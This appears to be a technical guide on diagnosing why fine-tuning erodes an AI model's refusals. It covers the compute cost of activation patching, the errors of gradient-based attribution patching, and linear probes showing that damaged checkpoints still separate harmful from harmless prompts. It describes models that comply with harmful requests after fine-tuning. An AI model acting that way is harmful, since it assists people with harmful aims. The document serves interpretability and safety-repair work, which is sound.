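### A layer sweep costs a few fine-tunes at most

In lockstep patching, both checkpoints process every token. Patching 32 layers on 40 prompts, with 192 generated tokens each, therefore takes 32 × 40 × 192 × 2 × 1.6 × 10¹⁰, or 7.9 × 10¹⁵, operations. Processing the prompts brings the total to 9.9 × 10¹⁵, which an A100 could in principle complete in 82 seconds. Lee and colleagues patched only eight layers in their main sweep, which lowers the total to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Repeating a sweep with states from harmless prompts, as a control, doubles the number of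 operations.

Suppose the fine-tune that caused the damage made three passes over 100 examples of 250 tokens each. Training takes 6N operations per token, so the fine-tune took 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. The full layer sweep takes nearly three times as many, and the eight-layer sweep takes fewer than the fine-tune. With 5,000 training examples instead of 100, the fine-tune would take 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the full sweep would add about 5% to that.

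Engineers can reduce the sweep's compute further by building the equivalent hybrid model described earlier and running it alone, which halves the arithmetic. They can also score only the first token of the answer, using the logit margin described earlier. They then run the aligned checkpoint once, save its states and make 32 patched runs without generating any text. This takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, fewer than the behavioural test.

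So computation is no reason to avoid a layer sweep on a model of this size. Kramár and colleagues, who propose a faster alternative to patching, say that performance isn't a problem when patching large components on short prompts and that their method would not help there.

### Where the cost explodes

A component sweep repeats the forward pass for every site. The example model has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. If engineers patch each head separately at each of 50 positions, they need 51,200 runs per prompt. The next table shows how quickly the compute grows as the sites become smaller. It assumes that engineers score only the first token, and its times assume 120 trillion operations per second on one A100.

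| Sites patched one at a time | Runs per prompt | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, all positions together | 32 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 9 seconds |
| Heads, all positions together | 1,024 | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 5 minutes |
| Layers, each position separately | 1,600 | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ | 7 minutes |
| Heads, each position separately | 51,200 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 hours |
| Heads, each position separately, prompts of 1,000 tokens | 1,024,000 | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 63 days |
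| MLP neurons, each position separately | 22.9 million | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 71 days |

The head sweep takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 450 times as many as the 100-example fine-tune, yet one GPU could finish it in an afternoon. Longer prompts make it impractical. A prompt twenty times as long has twenty times as many positions to patch, and each run processes twenty times as many tokens, so the sweep needs 400 times as much compute. Code that reuses the unpatched run can skip the layers below each patch and the positions before it. This saves about three quarters of the compute on average, but the sweep remains impractical for long prompts.

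Exhaustive patching takes more compute on larger models because they have more sites and each run takes more operations. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron sites in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each site once would take about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, or two thirds of the roughly 5.9 × 10²³ used to train Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens.

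Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then running activation patching only on the sites with the largest estimates. In the example, the estimates take 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, and verifying the top 100 sites on all 40 prompts takes another 3.2 × 10¹⁵. The total is about 1/500 of the operations needed for the full head sweep. Verification reveals sites that the filter ranked too high, but not important sites that it ranked too low, so the saving depends on how accurate the gradient estimate is.

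Engineers can also patch sites in groups and split up only the groups that matter. They might patch all the heads of each layer together (32 runs per prompt), then the single heads of the two most influential layers (64 runs), then the separate positions of the five best heads (250 runs). The compute for those 346 runs is 1.1 × 10¹⁶, about the same as for a lockstep layer sweep. Kramár and colleagues note that grouping assumes the sites' effects roughly add up, which fails in cases like the three-component circuit above, where two damaged parts both need restoring.

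More elaborate schemes save compute only in large studies. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch some components exactly on a few prompts and use the errors they find to correct the gradient estimates on later prompts. They project that the correction saves more compute than it uses within a few thousand prompts, but learning which components to verify can take tens of thousands. A team diagnosing one checkpoint with 40 prompts would never recover the initial compute.

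### Costs that an operation count misses

The estimate of 82 seconds for the layer sweep is too low, because models generate text much more slowly than they read it. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that a model reads all the tokens of a prompt together, so it fetches each weight from memory once and uses it many times. When it writes an answer, it produces one token at a time and has to fetch every weight again for each one. On the Google chip that the chapter analyses, about 240 answers would have to be in progress at once before arithmetic rather than memory limited the speed.

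Lee and colleagues generated answers in batches of eight. At two bytes per weight, each 8-billion-weight model occupies 16 gigabytes, and an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can read about 2,000 gigabytes per second. Reading the weights at each step therefore takes at least 8 milliseconds per model, or 16 for the pair. With 192 steps, five batches and 32 layers, the sweep takes at least 8 minutes. Putting all 40 prompts into one batch would reduce this to about two minutes. Research code that interrupts the model at every step may be several times slower, but even at ten times the minimum, the sweep would take less than an hour and a half. The head sweep only processes prompts, so its estimate of 3.8 hours is more realistic, and the two sweeps differ less in hours than in operations.

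Memory matters more for large models. EleutherAI advises adding up to 20% to the size of the weights when running a model, which gives about 19 gigabytes for one checkpoint in the example and 38 for two. Both fit on one 80-gigabyte card. Full fine-tuning with AdamW, a standard optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes, before counting hidden states, so a team that fine-tuned the model this way already has enough memory to diagnose it. Two checkpoints of 70 billion weights need about 336 gigabytes, or five such cards. Several arrangements avoid loading both at once:

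- After a LoRA fine-tune, the two checkpoints share their original weights, and switching the adapter off gives the aligned one.
- For patches scored on the first token, engineers can save the aligned states to disk and then unload that model. The residual-stream states for all 40 prompts and 32 layers take about half a gigabyte.
- Attribution patching can use saved states too, but its backward pass has to keep intermediate results for the damaged checkpoint. By the formula that EleutherAI give, these take roughly a quarter of a gigabyte per 50-token prompt.
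- The SVD needs only one pair of matrices at a time.

Lack of access can rule out a test regardless of how much compute it needs, as it does for customers who fine-tune through a vendor's interface. Any comparison of internals between checkpoints also requires the exact checkpoint the fine-tune started from. A team that has overwritten that checkpoint and cannot download it again can still train a new probe on the damaged model, but it cannot patch in activations from the original aligned model or compute a weight difference.

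For every test except the weight difference, compute grows in proportion to the number of prompts needed for a stable estimate. At a refusal rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points with 40 prompts, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. Forty prompts are enough to show a jump as large as the one in Llama between layers 12 and 15, but not to detect a head that changes refusal by two points. Such a head changes one answer in 50. Fewer than six changed answers could easily be due to chance, so the test needs at least 300 prompts even if every change goes in the same direction. Large sweeps also produce false findings. If none of the 51,200 head sites had an effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 2,560 of them.

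For models of this size, people's time usually costs more than the GPU. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the head sweep costs about $8. Writing the patching code, matching the chat templates, running the self-patch check and interpreting the results can take a day or two the first time, but much less once a team has a working tool. Probes and direction cosines need simpler code because they only read hidden states.

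### When another test is worth running

An extra test pays only if some possible result would change the repair or the release decision. Decision theory expresses this as the value of information. Let C(a) be the cost of taking action a, including the cost of a failed repair, and let x be the result of the test. The value of the test is

V = min over a of E[C(a)] − E over x of (min over a of E[C(a) | x]).

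The first term is the expected cost of the best action without the test. The second is the average expected cost when the team picks the best action after seeing the result. V is zero if the same action is best after every result, however much the team learns about the model. The test is worthwhile if it costs less than V.

For a release decision, internal tests often have no value by this rule. If a company won't release a model that refuses fewer than 90% of harmful requests, and its checkpoint refuses 40%, no patching result will get that checkpoint released. The company will also have to repeat the behavioural test after any repair. Knowing where the safety loss occurs has value only when someone can use it, which can depend on the number of harmful training examples. Lee and colleagues used the recovery depth to decide which layers to freeze and then repeated the harmful training. With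 five harmful examples, the freeze kept Llama's refusal above 90%, but with 100, refusal still fell to nearly zero in all six models.

In this example with invented numbers, a team can repair its model in two ways. Retraining it on refusals and checking it again takes 20 hours of work and works no matter where the damage is. Restoring a few layers from the aligned checkpoint takes 5 hours but works only if the damage is concentrated in those layers. If that fails, the team has to retrain, for a total of 25 hours. The team estimates a 20% chance that the damage is concentrated.

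Without a test, trying the layers first takes 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 21 hours on average, so the team should retrain at once, which takes 20 hours. A patching experiment that always gave the right answer would reduce the average to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 17 hours. That saves 3 hours, so the experiment is worth running if the code already exists but not if someone needs two days to write it.

Now suppose a signal that takes little compute is wrong 20% of the time, whichever kind of damage the model has. When it indicates concentrated damage, the chance of concentrated damage rises to 50%, and trying the layers first becomes the better choice, at 15 hours on average. Across all results the team spends an average of 18.4 hours, so the signal is worth 1.6 hours, and adding perfect patching can save only another 1.4. A signal that was wrong 45% of the time would be worth nothing, because it would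 raise the chance of concentrated damage only to 23%, and retraining at once would still be the better choice.

The result of the low-compute test also determines whether patching is worth running next. If the result is "concentrated" damage, perfect patching would save another 2.5 hours on average, compared with 0.9 hours if the result is "spread out". If patching takes an hour, it is worth running only after a "concentrated" result.

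## Estimating patch effects from gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of an activation patch without running it. One backward pass through the damaged checkpoint gives an estimate for every layer, attention head, neuron and token position, so engineers can use it to choose which sites to test exactly. The estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly as an activation moves from its damaged value to its aligned one. It can be badly wrong where the actual response is strongly nonlinear.

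### From an exact patch to a gradient

Let h_D be the damaged checkpoint's state at some site, h_A the aligned checkpoint's state at the same site on the same prompt, and δ = h_A − h_D the difference. Let M(h) be the damaged checkpoint's refusal margin when that site holds the vector h. The exact effect of the patch is

Δ = M(h_D + δ) − M(h_D).

Taylor's theorem expands the patched margin around the damaged state:

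M(h_D + δ) = M(h_D) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms.

Here g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes with each entry of the state. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the linear term:

Δ ≈ g·δ.

In an invented example, a state has two entries, with h_D = (1, 2), h_A = (1.5, 1) and g = (3, −0.5). Then δ = (0.5, −1) and the estimate is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 logits. If the two checkpoints' margins differ by 10 logits, the site accounts for an estimated 0.2 of the lost refusal.

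In the single-model version, δ is the difference between the states on two prompts. With two checkpoints, the gradient must be computed on the damaged one, because its upper layers would process the patched state. Using the aligned checkpoint's gradient and reversing the sign of δ estimates the effect of the opposite patch, in which states from the damaged checkpoint remove refusal in the aligned one.

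The score has to change smoothly with the state. A refusal rate over complete answers, such as the one Lee and colleagues used, has no usable gradient, because the model either picks a token or doesn't. A first-token margin like that of Guo and colleagues works, but its gradient covers only the leading refusal token and the leading compliance token in the damaged run. If the aligned checkpoint would open its refusal with another token, the estimate can miss part of the effect.

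Gradient estimates also fail for some smooth scores. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) warn against using the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the unpatched run. It is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the unpatched run is at its minimum. The gradient there is zero, which makes every estimated patch effect zero.

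### Where the straight line fails

An attention head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at the others, and the softmax function turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. When only one key varies, its weight follows the S-shaped curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the refusal margin is 10σ(z) plus a constant, where σ(z) is a head's attention weight on the harmful word in a request. Fine-tuning lowers z from 2 in the aligned checkpoint to −6, which reduces the weight from 0.88 to 0.0025.

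Restoring z raises the margin by 8.78. But the gradient at z = −6 is 0.0247, and multiplying it by the difference of 8 gives an estimate of 0.20, so a head that accounts for nearly nine logits would look unimportant. Starting from the aligned checkpoint instead, the same method estimates a loss of 8.40, close to the actual 8.78. Kramár and colleagues found many underestimates like the first among queries and keys in Pythia-12B, an open research model.

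Gradient estimates can also miss a head whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose restoring a head directly raises the refusal margin by 5 but also triggers a later head that lowers it by 4.5, for a true effect of 0.5. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

Even without either problem, the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide when δ is large. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

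The approximation is risky for whole layers because patching one changes a great deal at once. Kramár and colleagues doubt that it holds there and suggest ordinary patching instead.

The linear form also leaves out interactions between sites, because the estimate for a group is always the sum of the estimates for its members. If refusal returns only when two heads are restored together, the gradient for each head may be near zero, and the estimate for the pair would then be near zero too.

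### Poor estimates that still found the circuit

In an early test, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for the connections, or edges, between components of a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took the slope to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but it is weak evidence for that. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and two sets of scores with that correlation and equal spread would give a slope of 0.52 even if neither set were larger overall. Their check on individual outlying edges is more convincing. As they moved an edge gradually from one state to the other, the score followed a flattening curve, and the straight-line estimate overshot it.

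Keeping the edges with the largest estimates nevertheless recovered known circuits better than ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) on two of three tasks. ACDC removes edges one at a time by exact patching and takes far more compute. Recovering a circuit requires only that the important edges rank above the others. In the task where the model had to name the person who receives something, as in "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave the keys to", only six edges outside the known circuit had estimates above 0.25 or below -0.25. However, researchers had worked out the benchmark circuits by hand, so the result doesn't show that gradients predict exact patches well.

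### Repairing saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues' variant, AtP\*, adds a separate fix for each of these two failures. For queries and keys, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. To apply this between checkpoints, engineers would combine the aligned queries with the damaged keys, calculate the resulting attention weights, and multiply the change in each weight by the gradient on that weight. In the invented example, the weight changes by 0.878 and the gradient is 10, so the corrected estimate is 8.78. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

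GradDrop corrects for cancellation by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute estimates. In the cancellation example, blocking the layer with the later head leaves only the direct effect of 5. In a 32-layer model where the other layers don't alter the estimate, the average is 0.21, compared with 0.05 without GradDrop. This is still less than half the true effect, but the head is much less likely to drop out of the ranking.

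For the attention sites Kramár and colleagues plotted, most of the improvement came from the softmax fix, while GradDrop moved up a few neurons that the plain method had ranked far too low. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the benefit of GradDrop. For a set of prompts, they recommend the softmax fix alone for attention sites and the plain method for neurons. This advice applies to a safety diagnosis with 40 harmful requests.

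Kramár and colleagues average absolute values over prompts as well, so that opposite effects don't cancel. Engineers who want to repair a model should keep the signed average too, because it indicates whether restoring a head would strengthen or weaken refusal.

### Following the curve in several steps

A more general remedy is to sample the gradient at several points between the damaged state and the aligned one. This is the method of integrated gradients. With m points, the estimate is

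Δ ≈ δ · (1/m) Σₖ g(h_D + (k/m)δ), for k = 1 to m.

A version that needs less compute averages the gradients at the two ends. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, used it because Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov had found that it did about as well as the full method when two prompts differ only in small, specific ways. When comparing prompts, the second gradient comes from an ordinary run on the other prompt. Doing the same with two checkpoints would take that gradient through the aligned checkpoint's weights, so the average would mix the restoring experiment with the removing one. To avoid this, the second gradient has to be computed separately in the damaged checkpoint, with the aligned state in place.

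Zhang and Wang keep the second-order term of the Taylor expansion instead:

Δ ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

For a state of 4,096 numbers, H has 16.8 million entries, but the formula uses only the product Hδ. A program can compute this Hessian-vector product without building H by differentiating the single number g·δ once more. When δ is too large for one step, Zhang and Wang divide it into K equal steps and apply the formula to each, which reduces their bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

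The saturated attention head shows how the variants compare. Its exact effect is 8.78.

| Method | Backward passes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the damaged state | 1 | 0.20 |
| Average of the gradients at both ends | 2 | 4.30 |
| One second-order step | 2 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 10 | 9.15 |
| Five second-order steps | 10 | 9.20 |

Zhang and Wang tested their correction on models with up to 9 billion weights. Besides the naming task, they used factual recall and a task in which the model must complete a range with a larger number. The next table gives the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

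| Model and task | Plain gradient | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, numbers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
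| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

For Llama on the naming task, five steps removed 82% of the error. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error because the difference between the states was too large. On factual recall, the correction hardly helped, and errors stayed near 50% or above in both of the larger models. Because the results vary by task as well as by model, an engineer can't infer from the correction's success on Llama whether it would work for refusal.

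The second-order term also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang divide its size by that of the plain estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|).

For the saturated head, R is about 4, so the score flags the estimate even though one second-order step doesn't correct it. They tested a threshold of 0.3 on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. It caught 89% of the estimates that were more than 50% off, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. In GPT-2, one head known to take part in the naming task ranked 7th by exact effect and 27th by plain gradient. Its score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

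For someone who can run exact patches, correcting the gradient estimates takes more compute than it saves. Each head needs its own Hessian-vector product, which takes one forward and two backward passes. By the operation counts used earlier, that is about five times the arithmetic of the single forward pass that would measure the head exactly. Even if all heads share the forward pass and the first backward pass, each correction still takes at least twice as much arithmetic as the exact patch. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only flagged heads in GPT-2 captures 97% of the gain with 28% of the compute. But R contains the same second-order term as the correction, so anyone who has computed R for a head has already done the work of correcting it. Patching doubtful heads exactly is simpler and removes the approximation error.

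Applying integrated gradients to each head separately takes even more compute. Zhang and Wang put it at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion weights or more.

### Correcting the estimates with a few exact patches

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of their cross-prompt correction (described under compute) that needs only one prompt. It relies on the observation that, on a given prompt, most of the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. They sort the components into eight groups by the size of the estimate and patch a few from each group exactly. They then add the median error of this sample to every unchecked estimate. For instance, if the sampled estimates are typically 0.02 too low, they raise all the unchecked ones by 0.02. They use the rest of the budget for exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

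The Gemma-2-9B experiment used 256 exact measurements for each MLP layer of 14,336 neurons. The correction reduced the average error by 17% on the naming task, 26% on factual recall and 20% on subject–verb agreement, compared with spending the same running time only on the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reductions were 14% to 18%.

The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error from only the largest estimates, the average error in Gemma nearly doubled on two tasks and fell by only 3% on the third. Engineers who patch only their top candidates therefore shouldn't use those errors to adjust the other estimates.

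The gain is less useful for repair than it looks from the percentages. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons, so the correction mainly improved the estimates of the many small effects. It would help someone adding up a whole layer's contribution, but a team looking for a few heads to restore would get almost the same list with or without it.

Corrections learned on one set of prompts and applied to another are less dependable. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% on the naming task in Qwen2.5-7B.

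### A gradient screen followed by exact patches

The most practical use of attribution patching is as the filter described earlier, with exact patches for the top-ranked sites. Syed and colleagues already found that running ACDC on the edges that survived their gradient ranking beat the ranking alone. For a damaged checkpoint, the hybrid procedure could look like this:

1. Compute g·δ for every site and prompt, with the softmax fix for queries and keys.
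2. Rank the sites by the size of their average estimate and patch the top 100 exactly.
3. Patch a random sample of the remaining sites exactly, drawn from several bands of estimated size.
4. If any sampled site has an effect comparable to the top candidates, treat the ranking as unreliable and patch sites in groups instead.
5. Restore the confirmed sites together and check that the model writes actual refusals.

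In the earlier example with 51,200 head sites, adding 300 randomly chosen sites to the screen and the top 100 raises the total to about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, still less than 1% of the full head sweep.

The random sample is meant to catch important sites with small estimates, but it will probably miss them if there are only a few. If none of the 300 sampled sites has a large effect, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the remaining 51,100 sites do, which could still be about 500 sites. If the screen had missed five important sites, the sample would include at least one of them only 3% of the time. The sample can therefore reveal that the ranking is broadly unreliable, but it can't confirm that the screen found every important site.

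Kramár and colleagues propose a stronger check. They repeatedly choose a large random subset of the low-ranked sites and patch those sites together. For each site, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't, then use a statistical test to set an upper limit on the effect of any missed site. One run gives information about thousands of sites, but the calculation assumes that effects roughly add up. Both this check and exact patches of single sites may miss damage that only a joint repair can undo.

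*Beyond Shallow Alignment* applied a similar hybrid to refusal, though within single models. It patched whole layers exactly, used gradients to rank the components of the five most influential layers, and then patched the MLPs and the top five attention heads exactly. It did not patch a random sample of the other heads. In a Llama model trained to refuse by ordinary fine-tuning, one late head had an exact effect of −0.33, which means that it worked against refusal. The paper also resampled its 256 prompt pairs and compared the resulting component rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.93 for one model and only 0.39 for another. Part of the disagreement between two rankings can therefore come from the choice of prompts rather than from the gradient.

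### Refusal between two checkpoints

No published test seems to have compared gradient estimates with exact patches between an aligned checkpoint and a damaged one that has lost refusal. The method's accuracy in this setting has to be inferred from other tasks, mostly ones where a single model processes two slightly different prompts.

The nearest match is *Weight Patching*, which compares a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, on the same prompt. It scores the model by how similar a hidden state is to a direction that represents the instruction. To estimate how transplanting a component's weights would affect that score, it multiplies each weight's change by its gradient and sums the results. It uses this estimate to screen neurons, because there are too many to test one by one, and reserves exact transplants for attention heads and top candidates. *Weight Patching*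 studies instruction following rather than refusal, and gradient estimates can be accurate for weights but not for hidden states, or the reverse.

Other results suggest that the estimates may not carry over. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with exact patching in models that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For changes to direction words in the instruction, the gradient estimate was the largest positive one of all, but the exact effect was negative. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tried a gradient baseline on the weight difference between base and chat models, and it failed to separate refusal from other abilities.

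A linear estimate may work for safety loss after a short LoRA fine-tune, which may move the hidden states only slightly. It may also fail, because turning compliance into refusal is a large change in behaviour and full fine-tuning can shift every component at every position. The effects of small shifts in single heads could be easy to estimate even if those of whole-layer differences are not.

A team can check the gradient estimates on its own model by comparing them with exact effects for every head. Patching each of the example model's 1,024 heads exactly, at all positions together, takes about five minutes by the earlier estimate. The gradient estimate for the same patch is the sum of g·δ over the positions. If the heads with the largest exact effects also have large estimates with the right sign, the estimates are a reasonable guide to where in the prompt those heads matter. If they don't,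 the team already has the exact values and can patch single positions in the strongest heads.

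## Reading hidden states with linear probes and the logit lens

Linear probes and the logit lens decode a model's hidden states without changing them. Researchers have used them to argue that damaged models still represent requests as harmful and merely fail to refuse them.

### Training a probe and freezing it

To build a linear probe, engineers run the aligned checkpoint on prompts labelled harmful or harmless and save the hidden state h at one layer, usually at the last token. Logistic regression then finds a vector w and a number b that make the score

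s = w·h + b

positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones, as far as possible.

The engineers then run the damaged checkpoint on prompts of the same kind and compute s with the old w and b. This *frozen* probe tests whether the old decoding still works. To test whether any linear decoding works, they train a *fresh* probe on the damaged checkpoint. If the frozen probe fails and the fresh one succeeds, fine-tuning has changed how the information is encoded without removing it.

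Two common measures of a probe's performance are accuracy and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of prompts on the correct side of a fixed threshold, here s = 0. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

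Fine-tuning can lower a probe's accuracy without changing its AUROC. Suppose three harmful prompts score 1, 2 and 3, and three harmless ones score −3, −2 and −1. If fine-tuning adds the same vector v to every hidden state, every score changes by w·v. With w·v = −4, the harmful prompts score −3 to −1 and the harmless ones −7 to −5. The AUROC is still 1, but all six scores are now negative, so the probe labels every prompt harmless and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

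### A probe can stay healthy when refusal is gone

Lee and colleagues ran this test on the six checkpoints from their patching experiments, after training on 100 harmful examples had brought refusal close to zero. They fitted probes at four depths, between 30% and 75% of the way through the layers, with three training seeds, giving 72 combinations of checkpoint, depth and seed. The frozen probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, so most harmful prompts still scored above most harmless ones, even though the models complied with nearly everything.

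Accuracy at the original threshold was much worse, ranging from 0.50 to 0.95. It was at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 combinations, on a balanced set where guessing gives 0.50. Accuracy was lower where fine-tuning had moved the average score further (rank correlation −0.80), so a shift like the one in the invented example explains much of the loss.

The AUROC needs baselines before it means anything. The table collects those that Lee and colleagues measured.

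| Classifier | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Six damaged checkpoints, same prompts as in training | 0.750–0.995 |
| Frozen probe | Damaged Llama checkpoints, new prompts | 0.824–0.942 |
| Bag of words | Original prompts, cross-validated | 0.834–0.846 |
| Bag of words | New prompts | 0.813 |
| Fresh probe | Three aligned checkpoints, cross-validated | 0.946–0.976 |
| Fresh probe | Their never-aligned base models, cross-validated | 0.907–0.944 |

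The main experiment fitted and tested the probe on the same 400 prompts, changing only the checkpoint. Each Llama state has 4,096 entries, so a linear classifier can separate 400 states almost perfectly using accidental details of single prompts. Some of those details probably survive fine-tuning, which would explain why the frozen probe reached 0.997 on a damaged Llama checkpoint when the cross-validated score on the aligned one was no higher than 0.973. The result on new prompts is lower but more trustworthy.

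A bag-of-words classifier uses only the words in a prompt, giving rare words more weight, and involves no language model. The frozen probes beat it in 67 of the 72 combinations, though prior exposure to the test prompts gave them an advantage. On new prompts, the weakest Llama probe scored only 0.011 higher than the classifier. This baseline would have scored far higher on the usual choice of data. Lee and colleagues drew both harmful and harmless prompts from one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, because word counts alone separate AdvBench's harmful requests from Alpaca's everyday ones with an AUROC of 0.992. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found the same problem across several combinations of datasets. Classifiers that count words and word pairs reached accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95, close to those of the probes.

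Probes pick up more than vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that they clearly beat word counts on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set, the probes lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

The comparison with base models is the strongest evidence against using a probe as a safety test. Probes separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in these models, which have had no alignment training, as in their aligned versions, with a gap of only 0.026 to 0.043. Lee and colleagues conclude that the separation that survives fine-tuning is "a property of the pretrained representation". If a probe still separates the prompts after fine-tuning, that rules out one explanation of safety loss, that fine-tuning erased the distinction between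 harmful and harmless requests. It is not evidence that any of the alignment training has survived, and it can't replace a test of the model's answers.

A probe's failure would be more informative than its success if a newly trained probe also failed, because later layers would then have no linear trace of harmfulness to use. This did not happen in any of these experiments.

### Moving the threshold

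If fine-tuning mainly shifts the scores, engineers can try to fix the probe by moving its threshold. A working probe could then screen requests before they reach the damaged model. Lee and colleagues kept w fixed and set the new threshold at the score that 95 of 100 harmless prompts fell below. This method has a target false-alarm rate of 5% and requires no harmful examples.

They tested four checkpoints on 200 harmful and 100 other harmless prompts. A probe that labeled every prompt harmless would score 0.33 on this mix. Recalibrated accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. In OLMo-2-7B, it was 0.96 to 0.97 at layer 9 but 0.63 to 0.70 at layer 24. In Llama, recalibration improved accuracy for 8 of the 12 combinations of depth and seed and lowered it for the other 4.

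The results were weaker when Llama was tested on new prompts. Recalibration raised balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, from 0.602 to 0.713. Since false-alarm rates were between 4% and 9%, the recalibrated probe caught only about half of the harmful requests. On a checkpoint fine-tuned with harmless data, recalibration lowered balanced accuracy at all four depths, by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points.

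The right threshold also depends on the prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. The ranking again held up better than the threshold. Probes trained on base models kept a similar AUROC on a reasoning model and a chat model derived from them, although this further training had rotated the direction that encodes harm by up to 35°. Even after a 35° rotation, most of the separation still lies along the old direction, since the cosine of 35° is 0.82. A team that uses a probe as a filter should recalibrate it on its own traffic after every fine-tune and measure the false alarms, though the filter will not make the model itself refuse more often.

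### Harmfulness and the decision to refuse

A probe can target either a request's harmfulness or the model's decision whether to refuse it, which are different properties. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that hidden states at the last token of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that the chat template adds, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. Removing these markers lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%. Adding the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction to the hidden states had opposite effects in a task designed to distinguish them.

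A decision probe uses the model's own behaviour as its labels. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of probe on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, before and after fine-tuning the models with LoRA on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematical, programming and general reasoning problems. The data were harmless, but the share of harmful answers to HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful prompts, rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. It did not rise in similar runs on Qwen2.5-14B or on two models from other families.

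The harmfulness probe distinguished the HEx-PHI prompts from 300 Alpaca prompts with an accuracy of 0.98 in both models before fine-tuning and 0.98 to 0.99 after it. Word counts can separate prompt sets like these, so the high accuracy is weak evidence that the models still represent harm.

The decision probe used only the HEx-PHI prompts and predicted whether the model would refuse or comply. The aligned 3B model refused about 274 of them and complied with 26, so a classifier that always predicts refusal has an accuracy of 0.917. The probe first beat this baseline at layer 18, where it reached 0.923, a margin of about two prompts. After fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to the baseline at every layer of both models. In Qwen2.5-14B, which fine-tuning had not made less safe, the probe's best accuracy rose from 0.95 to 0.97.

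Zhu and colleagues conclude that the damaged models still recognize harmful requests but fail when deciding whether to refuse them. The models' text offers some support, since 67% of the harmful answers with written reasoning mentioned a safety or ethical concern before the model complied.

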